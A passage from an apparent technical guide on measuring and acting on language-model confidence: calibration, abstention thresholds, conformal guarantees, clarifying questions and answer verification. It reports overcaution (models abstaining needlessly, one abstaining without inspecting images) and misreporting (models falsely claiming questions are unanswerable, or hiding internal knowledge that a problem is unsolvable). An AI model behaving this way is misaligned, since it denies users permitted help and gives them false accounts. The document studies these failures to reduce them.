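GPT-5.6 Sol has one point, nearly 16 percentage points below the diagonal. Fable 5's largest bin is almost on the diagonal, and its next largest is 21 points below. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Fable 5, though the result depends on where the bin boundaries are set.

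The simplest recalibration replaces each raw score with the accuracy of the answers in its bin. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% becomes 83%, which is correct on average but gives every answer the same score. Fable 5's scores in the nineties become 95% and its scores in the eighties become 65%, so they still separate safer answers from riskier ones. But the 65% comes from 13 right answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 41% to 85%, so a team would need far more labeled answers before relying on it.

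Semantic entropy needs the same treatment because it is not a probability. In this invented example, a team labels 300 answers from its own work and gets the following results.

| Entropy | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| Above 0, up to 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Above 0.7 | 40 | 14 | 35% |

A new answer with an entropy of 0.90 gets a confidence of 35%. One with an entropy of zero gets 94% rather than 100%, because 12 of the 200 unanimous answers were wrong. Recalibration can thus account for self-consistent errors on average, but it cannot identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

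With few labels, a smooth curve is less erratic than separate bins. A common choice is $\hat p = 1/(1+e^{-(a+bs)})$, where $s$ is the raw score and $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit the labelled answers. This curve changes the numbers but keeps their order (or reverses it, as for entropy), so it cannot improve a score that ranks answers badly.

The correction applies only to the model, prompt and kind of work that the labelled answers came from. Mistakes in the labels also make it less accurate. When Sánchez tried a marking program that accepted more formats for dates, amounts and company names, 46 of roughly 1,470 answers that had been marked wrong were marked right. A team that recalibrated on the stricter marks would make the model look less reliable than it is.

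### What is possible with and without the model's weights

A hospital that uses a model through a commercial interface sees mostly text, while an operator that runs an open model on its own machines can read everything the model computes.

| Signal | Extra cost per answer | Through a commercial interface |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Only if the provider supplies them |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Yes |
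| Agreement | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | Yes, by counting answers |
| Probe | Usually a fraction of a second, after the cost of labelling and training | Not on the rented model itself |

For someone renting access to a model, the cheapest way to start is to ask the model how confident it is, and the wording of the request affects how reliable the stated confidence is. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how many points it would get for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and added a short list of principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Its expected calibration error on questions about obscure facts fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

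For requests where an error would do most harm, the renter can then add a check on whether repeated answers agree, and put the same question to another company's model to catch some of the errors that the first model repeats consistently. Combining signals seems worthwhile. *BEACON* reports that adding 30 other measures, such as whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded, raised the AUROC from 0.595 to 0.825 in its best run. The renter should check the calibration again whenever the provider changes the model.

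The operator can do all of this, and can also train probes on its own documents or read the commit-abstain margin before the model writes anything. Given the Hussain and Kantarcioglu results, a probe that worked on general questions may be no better than chance on contracts, so the operator must test any score on its own material. Once a score has passed that test, the operator can use it to decide which answers to withhold.

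Someone renting a model can get part of the same benefit by passing its answer through a smaller open model and running a probe on the smaller model's activations. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on five open models, the probes' AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model cannot recognise some of the true facts that a larger one supplies. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the drop could be greater on text from a current commercial model.

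## Having the model abstain or ask

In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold usually lowers the share of errors among the answers given, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. The error penalty $L$ sets the threshold, $t = L/(1+L)$, and so determines how much coverage is worth giving up.

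In an invented example, a team labels 1,000 answers from its own work and sorts them into three groups by confidence. Each right answer earns one point, each wrong answer loses $L$ points, and abstaining earns nothing.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Right | Score at $L=9$ | Score at $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 | 98% | 588 − 108 = 480 | 588 − 36 = 552 |
| Medium | 250 | 40 | 84% | 210 − 360 = −150 | 210 − 120 = 90 |
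| Low | 150 | 75 | 50% | 75 − 675 = −600 | 75 − 225 = −150 |

At $L=9$ the threshold is 0.9, and only the high group is worth answering. At $L=3$ it falls to 0.75, and the medium group is worth answering too. The next table shows the totals across the groups.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Errors among answers | Total at $L=9$ | Total at $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2.0% | 480 | 552 |
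| High and medium | 85% | 6.1% | 330 | 642 |
| All | 100% | 12.7% | −270 | 492 |

At $L=9$ the team can accept at most a 10% chance of error on each answer. The medium group has an error rate of 16%, so answering it would lose the team 150 points, even though the 6.1% error rate in the middle row is below the threshold.

Answering only the high group prevents 115 wrong answers but also withholds 285 right ones. For the engineering firm with $L=99$, even the high group totals $588 - 1{,}188 = -600$, so the firm would need a better score, or a check that catches most errors, before letting the model answer anything.

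### Telling the model what an error costs

A team can also state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues call a question with its scoring rule attached an "open rubric" question. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models, first with no scoring rule and then with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They expressed each penalty as partial credit for abstaining, so at a penalty of 3, "I don't know" earned 75% of the credit for a right answer.

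They tested each model alone and with the two-answer check, which abstains if the model judges that its two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: alone | With check | Score at stated penalty of 1: alone | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

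The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its penalised score. Kalai and colleagues also applied the penalty of 1 to answers that the models gave without being told of it, which separates the effect of the check from the effect of stating the penalty. Without the check, GPT-5 then scored 0.05, so about 44% of its answers must have been wrong. With the check it scored 0.28, with about 14% wrong. The check therefore removed roughly 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Stating the penalty without the check raised GPT-5's score only to 0.18, so the check helped this model more than the instruction did.

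At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The check improved scores at these penalties too, though it can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

Instructions can also make a model abstain less. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but only 1.5% when told that abstaining earned nothing. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. A line such as "always give your best answer", left in a prompt from an earlier project, could have the same effect on a deployed system.

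Zong and colleagues tested their prompt, I-CALM, on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. I-CALM tells the model how answers will be scored, asks for its confidence and gives it a list of principles. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. Answering with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ points on average, which is more than abstaining earns when $p$ is above 0.7. The table compares I-CALM with a plain question and with permission to say "I don't know". Each cell gives coverage, then the share of errors among the answers given.

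| Model | Plain question | Permission to abstain | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 29%, 22.0% | 56%, 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44.4% | 70%, 32.5% | 71%, 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68.3% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 45%, 51.5% |

Given simple permission to abstain, Llama answered one question in 500. Zong and colleagues made each model guess after it abstained, to see what it would have answered. With simple permission, GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the answers it would have gotten right. With I-CALM, it withheld only 19% of them and still withheld 64% of the wrong ones. Asking for a confidence figure prevented much of the needless caution. When the researchers removed that request from the prompt, coverage fell from 56% to 25%.

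However, the models do not seem to calculate a threshold from the points. Raising the announced penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini decline almost everything, but the error rate among its answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that error rate to 28.5%, although with those points the model should have abstained every time. Kalai and colleagues saw little difference between the two wordings in a small trial, so this may be a quirk of one model. Either way, a team has to measure how much a stated penalty changes a model's behaviour.

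Applying the cut-off outside the model avoids this problem and sometimes works as well as I-CALM. At the same coverage, ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by its stated confidence gave an error rate of 32.3%, slightly lower than I-CALM's. I-CALM did better on the other two models.

### Combining an instruction with an outside gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined both approaches. The prompt tells the model to abstain when evidence is insufficient, and a separate program can block whatever the model produces. The program averages three scores between 0 and 1: agreement among three answers ($A$), stability when the question is reworded ($P$), and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text ($C$). It blocks the answer when

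$$1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55 .$$

The main test ran 50 items, ten each of five kinds, on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all several generations old. The instruction alone eliminated hallucinations in the two GPT-4o models but made them refuse one of the ten answerable items. The gate alone let every answerable item through, but when two supplied sources contradicted each other, it also let through 70% of the GPT-4o models' answers, all of which counted as hallucinations. These answers can pass the gate because a model that picks one source answers consistently and uses words that appear in the text. With $A=0.67$, $P=0.46$ and $C=0.26$, the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these cases, the formula gives 0.54, just under the limit.

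Together the two mechanisms reached 96% to 98% accuracy with 0% to 4% hallucination. For the two GPT-4o models, the instruction alone produced the same figures. The gate helped mainly with GPT-3.5-turbo. In a second test of 100 questions with no supporting text, that model abstained on only 62 when instructed to, and on all 100 once the gate was added. Every question in that test counted abstention as correct, so a system that refused everything would also have scored 100. Because the study used so few items, it is best read as a demonstration that the two mechanisms fail on different cases.

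### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

A confidence cut-off that looks safe on labelled answers may do so only by chance. Conformal methods allow for this when choosing the cut-off, without assuming anything about how the model works or how good its confidence score is. The simplest version limits the share of all requests for which the user receives a wrong answer.

1. Choose the limit $\alpha$, say 2% of requests.
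2. Collect $n$ past requests of the kind the system will receive, score the model's answers and label them right or wrong.
3. For each possible cut-off $\lambda$, count $W(\lambda)$, the wrong answers that score at or above it.
4. Use the lowest cut-off for which
$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the next answer is wrong and is not withheld. In the invented set of 1,000, answering only the high group gives $13/1{,}001$, or 1.3%, which is within the limit. Adding the medium group gives $53/1{,}001$, or 5.3%, which exceeds it.

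The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new request could equally well have appeared anywhere among the labelled ones. If this holds, the chance that the system releases an error on the next request is at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible labelled sets and future requests. This error rate is calculated over all requests, including those the system declines.

Limiting the error rate among the answers given requires a different calculation, because that rate can rise or fall as the cut-off rises. One approach is to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each cut-off, with a stricter standard when there are more cut-offs to try. Zong and colleagues develop two rules of this kind for stated confidence. In the invented set, with three cut-offs and 95% confidence overall, the bounds are just under 4% for the high group, about 8% with the medium group added,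 and about 15% for all groups. A team that has promised at most 5% errors can therefore let the model answer only the high group.

The guarantee holds only on average and may not hold for a particular patient or type of request. If a tenth of requests concern children, a system could get 20% of those wrong and none of the rest, and its average error rate would still be 2%. The guarantee also does not make a weak score more informative, so a system with a weak score meets a strict limit by declining nearly every request. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) adds a second guarantee, on how often the model answers at all. Its method had the highest average accuracy of those compared on six datasets, but that was still only 75.0% of the answers given.

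The more common danger in practice is that live requests stop resembling the labelled ones. Suppose that 30 of the 600 high-confidence requests lacked an essential item, and that 6 of those 30 answers were wrong, compared with 6 of the other 570. A new referral form then omits a field, and incomplete requests rise from 5% of the high-confidence group to 30%. The expected error rate becomes

$$0.30 \times \frac{6}{30} + 0.70 \times \frac{6}{570} \approx 6.7\% ,$$

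more than three times the original 2%, although nobody has touched the model or the cut-off. The 5% promise no longer holds, and nothing in the system would show it.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) address this kind of shift. A standard correction gives more weight to the labelled cases that resemble current traffic. Here that would make the estimate depend heavily on 30 incomplete requests, and no weighting can help with kinds of request missing from the labelled set. A team that changes a form, opens a new clinic or switches models should label a fresh sample.

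### When the request is incomplete

A low confidence score does not identify what information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner did not state. Answering "I don't know" would be safe but would leave out useful information. The model could instead ask what the dog weighs, or explain that the dose is 5 mg times the weight in kilograms, so a 10 kg dog would get 50 mg.

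Asking is often worth more than abstaining. Suppose a letter omits a patient's kidney function, and the usual dose would be right for 70% of such patients. At $L=9$, answering anyway is worth $0.7 - 9\times0.3 = -2.0$. If a question costs the equivalent of 0.2 right answers in delay and makes the model 98% likely to be right, asking is worth

$$0.98 - 9\times0.02 - 0.2 = 0.60 ,$$

compared with zero for abstaining. If nobody is available to reply, a conditional answer may be the next best choice, provided there are only a few cases and the reader can tell which one applies.

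For a fixed task, an ordinary program can check whether the required fields are present, but checking free text usually requires a model. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to find questions that lack necessary context, such as the one in its title, which does not specify a championship. Models did significantly worse on these questions, and consistently improved when the researchers rewrote them to include the missing context without changing the expected answer. Some apparent hallucinations are therefore best fixed by changing the form that users fill in.

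Models are better at noticing that information is missing than at identifying what is missing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems for which they knew exactly which facts were missing. On logic problems, the tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never judged an incomplete problem to be complete. But when two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the right two facts more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20% of the time when three were missing. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

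After a poor first question, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information nearly as often as after a good one, as long as their second question asked for a needed fact. Stopping too early was a larger problem than a poor first question. In tasks built from clinical guidelines, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even if they eventually learned every necessary fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next.

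Prompting alone may not produce good questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked for clarification on every request or asked vague questions that didn't address the missing information. They addressed this with reinforcement learning. A team that doesn't train the model can instead list the items each task requires, in order of how much they affect the result. The model then asks for the first missing item and checks the list again after each reply. Teams can test this with simulated conversations like those in *When and What to Ask* (2026), where the model gets a missing item only if it asks for it.

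### How well models abstain without help

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: no known answer, a false premise, outdated facts, a subjective answer, missing context or unclear intent. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it answered part of the question. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

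Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. The models detected nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none in MediQ, a medical one. Llama models performed about equally well at sizes from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without that training. The reasoning sometimes included a note that information was missing, but the model then invented it and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved but don't indicate this in their answers. A carefully written system prompt improved abstention, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

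The findings on size and reasoning also appear in newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested abstention on 6,069 robot instructions paired with images. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning reduced it. The six models in the paper's main comparison abstained on only 2.6% of instructions that could refer to more than one object.

Some of the latest models abstain too often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They asked each model every question three times with the right answer among the options and three times with a wrong answer in its place. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for OpenAI's Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by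 only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra. Astra's abstentions were therefore only weak evidence that the right answer was missing. But the small change may partly reflect ignorance of Arctic science, since a model that doesn't know the subject has reason to abstain in both versions.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tested models that used tools to answer questions about satellite images. Most did well when the evidence was insufficient, with ten models abstaining in at least 30 of 36 runs. But on 41 answerable questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs, compared with 8.1% for GPT-6 Sol. When they did answer, Astra was right in 98.0% of runs and Sol in 77.9%. Across all the image-recognition questions, Astra typically abstained after two tool calls, and in 95% of those runs it had not looked at an image. The remedy in this case is to require the model to look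 at an image before it abstains.

### What too much caution costs

Whether a model abstains too much depends on $L$. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions about January to September 2026. When it had to choose an answer, it got 53.8% right. With an "I don't know" option it abstained 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its few answers were right. Per 100 questions, that is 53.8 right and 46.2 wrong without the option, and 3.5 right and about 0.06 wrong with it. Forcing an answer scores higher only while

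$$53.8 - 46.2L > 3.5 - 0.06L ,$$

or $L$ below about 1.1. For most serious uses Astra's extreme caution is the better of these two settings, although a cut-off somewhere between them might beat both.

The same reasoning applies to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025). It took questions on which models chose "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%, and the paper concludes that the abstentions reflected a bias. At 66% accuracy, though, abstaining is the right choice whenever $L$ is above about 1.9. More worryingly, for at least 94.6% of these abstentions, the models gave the false explanation that the question was unanswerable. A user who believes that explanation will stop looking for an answer that exists.

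Users react to abstention in different ways. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a trial of an assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports and declines when its evidence is weak. It declined 40% to 70% of queries when it had about 50 reports, and under 10% once it had more than 4,000. Most of the 20 users interviewed welcomed the honesty, and some took a refusal as a sign of a research gap. Two saw abstention as a limitation, and one of them said they would switch to Google after repeated refusals. Others wanted the assistant to suggest a narrower question or another source.

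Abstention can also make people more willing to accept the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser withheld advice on two decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, people who rated themselves as experts accepted it 53.3% of the time if the adviser had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it never had. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The advice was always sound and the abstentions were random, so the experiment does not show whether experts would also accept more bad advice.

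A user who leaves for a less careful source changes the calculation, because abstaining is then no longer worth zero. Suppose a share $d$ of the people the system declines turn to a source that is right with probability $q$. Answering is better when

$$p - L(1-p) > d\,\bigl[q - L(1-q)\bigr] .$$

In the invented set, the medium group has $p=0.84$ and $L=9$, so answering is worth −0.6 per question. If the other source is right 60% of the time, using it is worth −3.0 per question on average. Refusing to answer the medium group therefore does more harm than answering if more than one in five of those people go to the other source. The model should still not answer the low group, because its answers there are right only 50% of the time, which is worse than the other source. A refusal that connects the user to a pharmacist or a duty engineer reduces $d$, which weakens the case for answering questions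 the model will often get wrong.

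## Checking an answer before it is used

A confidence threshold lets some errors through, including those a model makes every time. A verifier is a model, program or person that checks a model's answer before anyone acts on it. Its value depends on how many errors it catches and whether it misses the same ones as the other checks.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. That is 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about 70% of the flags are false alarms. Of the 865 answers that pass, 10 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

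Suppose a second verifier with the same rates checks the answers that passed the first. If its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 8 of the remaining 10 errors and flags about 86 more right answers, leaving 2 wrong answers in about 772, or 0.3%. If it misses the same errors as the first, all 10 remain, but it still flags right answers. That leaves 10 wrong answers in about 780, so the error rate rises slightly, to 1.3%.

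The difference is large for the engineering firm, where one wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones. With one verifier, the answers that pass score $855 - 99\times10 = -135$. A second, independent verifier raises the score to about +571, but one that misses the same errors as the first lowers it to about −220.

The error rate among answers that pass a verifier also depends on the original error rate. A verifier that misses a share $m$ of wrong answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of right ones multiplies the odds of error by $m/(1-f)$, here $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$. If 20% of the original answers were wrong, 5.3% of those that passed would be wrong.

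The main checks, from least to most independent of the model that answered, are:

- The same model rereads its answer.
- The same model answers separate questions about the facts in it.
- A different model reads it.
- A program tests a formal property of it.
- A program looks up each cited item in an authoritative register.

### Asking the same model to reread its answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense multiple-choice questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request to review may have led the model to choose one of them.

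Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the known right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Someone who already has the right answers does not need the model, so these gains are weak evidence that the method would help in practice.

Newer models do better, but mostly on tasks where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. A solution is hard to find but can be checked by going down the list. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

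In a second pass over its answers to expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers in 10.6% of cases and changed right answers to wrong ones in 9.3%, so its accuracy rose by only about one point. A clinician who saw only the net gain would not know how often the second pass had introduced an error.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this trade-off. Let $a$ be the model's initial accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

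$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h ,$$

which is positive only when $a < r/(r+h)$. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Revision would have helped a model with an initial accuracy below about 87%. Llama started at 89%, so it lost about one point.

Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. On the reading questions, all five wordings of the instruction lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful requests to switch answers lowered it more than a neutral one.

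The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule for current models, but the risk it identified remains. A model good enough for serious work starts with high accuracy, so it has many right answers that a check could change to wrong ones. It may also have checked its work already. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This may explain why an extra self-check added little for the newer models.

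A model may also be worse at spotting errors in its own text than in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites work by Tsui on 14 open models. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the text came from a user or a tool. Adding the word "Wait" cut this failure rate by 89.3%, so the models had the ability to correct these errors but often did not use it.

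A model can check an answer in a fresh session, without the conversation that led to it, but the benefit is uncertain. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a model looked for errors planted in code and documents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was 28.6% in a fresh session, 27.1% in a single review in the original session, and 21.7% in a second review in the original session. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant.

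Using a self-check to flag answers is safer than using it to replace them, because a false alarm then withholds a right answer instead of turning it into a wrong one. The team still has to test the check on its own task, because *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checks improved the ranking of right and wrong answers for some models and worsened it for others.

### Chain-of-verification

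In 2023, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced a more structured self-check. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts. If a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, one question is where she was born.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
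4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version. Since the model gives Clinton's birthplace as Chicago, it removes her from the list.

The method works when a model can state a fact if asked directly but fails to use it while writing something longer. Llama 65B got only about 17% of the names in its lists right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly.

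Keeping the draft out of step 3 matters because a model tends to repeat an earlier mistake if it is in the prompt. In biographies, the share of facts that an automatic checker could support rose from 55.9% without the method to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt. It reached 63.7% with a separate prompt for each question, and 71.4% with a further prompt to compare each answer with the draft. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, possibly because the model tends to answer yes whether or not the stated fact is correct.

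Part of the improvement came from shorter answers. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Unsupported facts fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, while supported ones fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The lists lost a larger share of their correct names. In the version with the highest accuracy on the politicians task, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Teams testing this method should therefore measure omissions as well as errors.

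Checking an answer with separate questions cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, the model may confirm its own wrong answer. The original experiments used a 2023 model that did not reason before answering, so the gains may be smaller for a current model that already checks its work.

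### Using a different model

Using a different model to check an answer avoids any bias a model has towards its own earlier answer. Lu and colleagues compared self-checks with checks by other models across 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the opening example, this is $98.8\% - 95\% = 3.8$ points. Self-checks produced the smallest gains, and checks by models from a different family produced the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own family. Gains were largest in maths and logic.

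Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%.

However, the different model was GPT-5.4, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the same-model review. The records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors, so the 80% catch rate in the opening example seems too high for this kind of work.

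### How far models share errors

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

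Models' errors can overlap more in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote does not show which one.

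Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to checking a claim against a document. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided only as much information as $9/(1+8\times0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, which is too low to accept a dose or a deadline without further checking. The test deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on clearer material.

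Adding more models does not eliminate shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2%, while the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2.3%. No method of picking among the models' answers can get these problems right. The models' confidence does not expose shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared on a small set of science questions.

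The effect on a pair of verifiers follows from a formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026). If the verifiers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of wrong answers, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)} .$$

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models in pairs on true and false statements. For one method of reading a verdict from a model's activations, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. The table shows what these correlations imply for the 50 wrong answers in the opening example, assuming that false alarms on right answers are independent.

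| Second verifier | Correlation with the first | Errors that pass both | Error rate among passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, independent | 0 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| Misses 20%, different family | 0.26 | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| Misses 20%, same family | 0.36 | 4.9 | 0.6% |
| Misses 10%, same family | 0.36 | 3.2 | 0.4% |
| Misses 20%, same blind spots | 1 | 10.0 | 1.3% |

A second verifier that shares a typical proportion of its errors with the first is still worth having, but it lets through about twice as many errors as an independent one would. Halving its miss rate helps more than choosing it from another family. Direct measurements by Gorbett and colleagues agree with this. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families, and the difference was slightly reversed with another way of reading the activations.

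Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from switching families, probably because their verifiers judged answers that a model had written. Using a verifier from a different family avoids a model's tendency to accept its own reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues used statements that no model had written, so switching families could not provide this benefit.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without labelled data by giving both verifiers a claim and its opposite, for example that a bridge is longer than 200 metres and that it is not. If both verifiers accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. Suppose they both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both verifiers accept the false statement and reject the true one, so the test cannot distinguish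 their verdicts from correct ones.

### Translating a claim into logic

Some claims follow from written rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit or whether a design meets a standard. A program called a solver can test these claims by working out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. The check works as follows:

1. A language model or a person translates the policy into logical rules. The team does this once and tests the result.
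2. For each answer, a language model translates the facts of the case and the claim into the same terms.
3. The solver tests whether the rules and facts could hold while the claim is false. If they could not, the claim follows from the policy.
4. The solver tests whether the rules, the facts and the claim could all hold. If they could not, the claim contradicts the policy.
5. If both are possible, the policy and the facts do not settle the claim.

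Suppose an invented policy gives study leave to permanent staff with at least 12 months' service. With $m$ for months of service, the rule is

$$\text{permanent} \wedge (m \ge 12) \;\rightarrow\; \text{eligible} .$$

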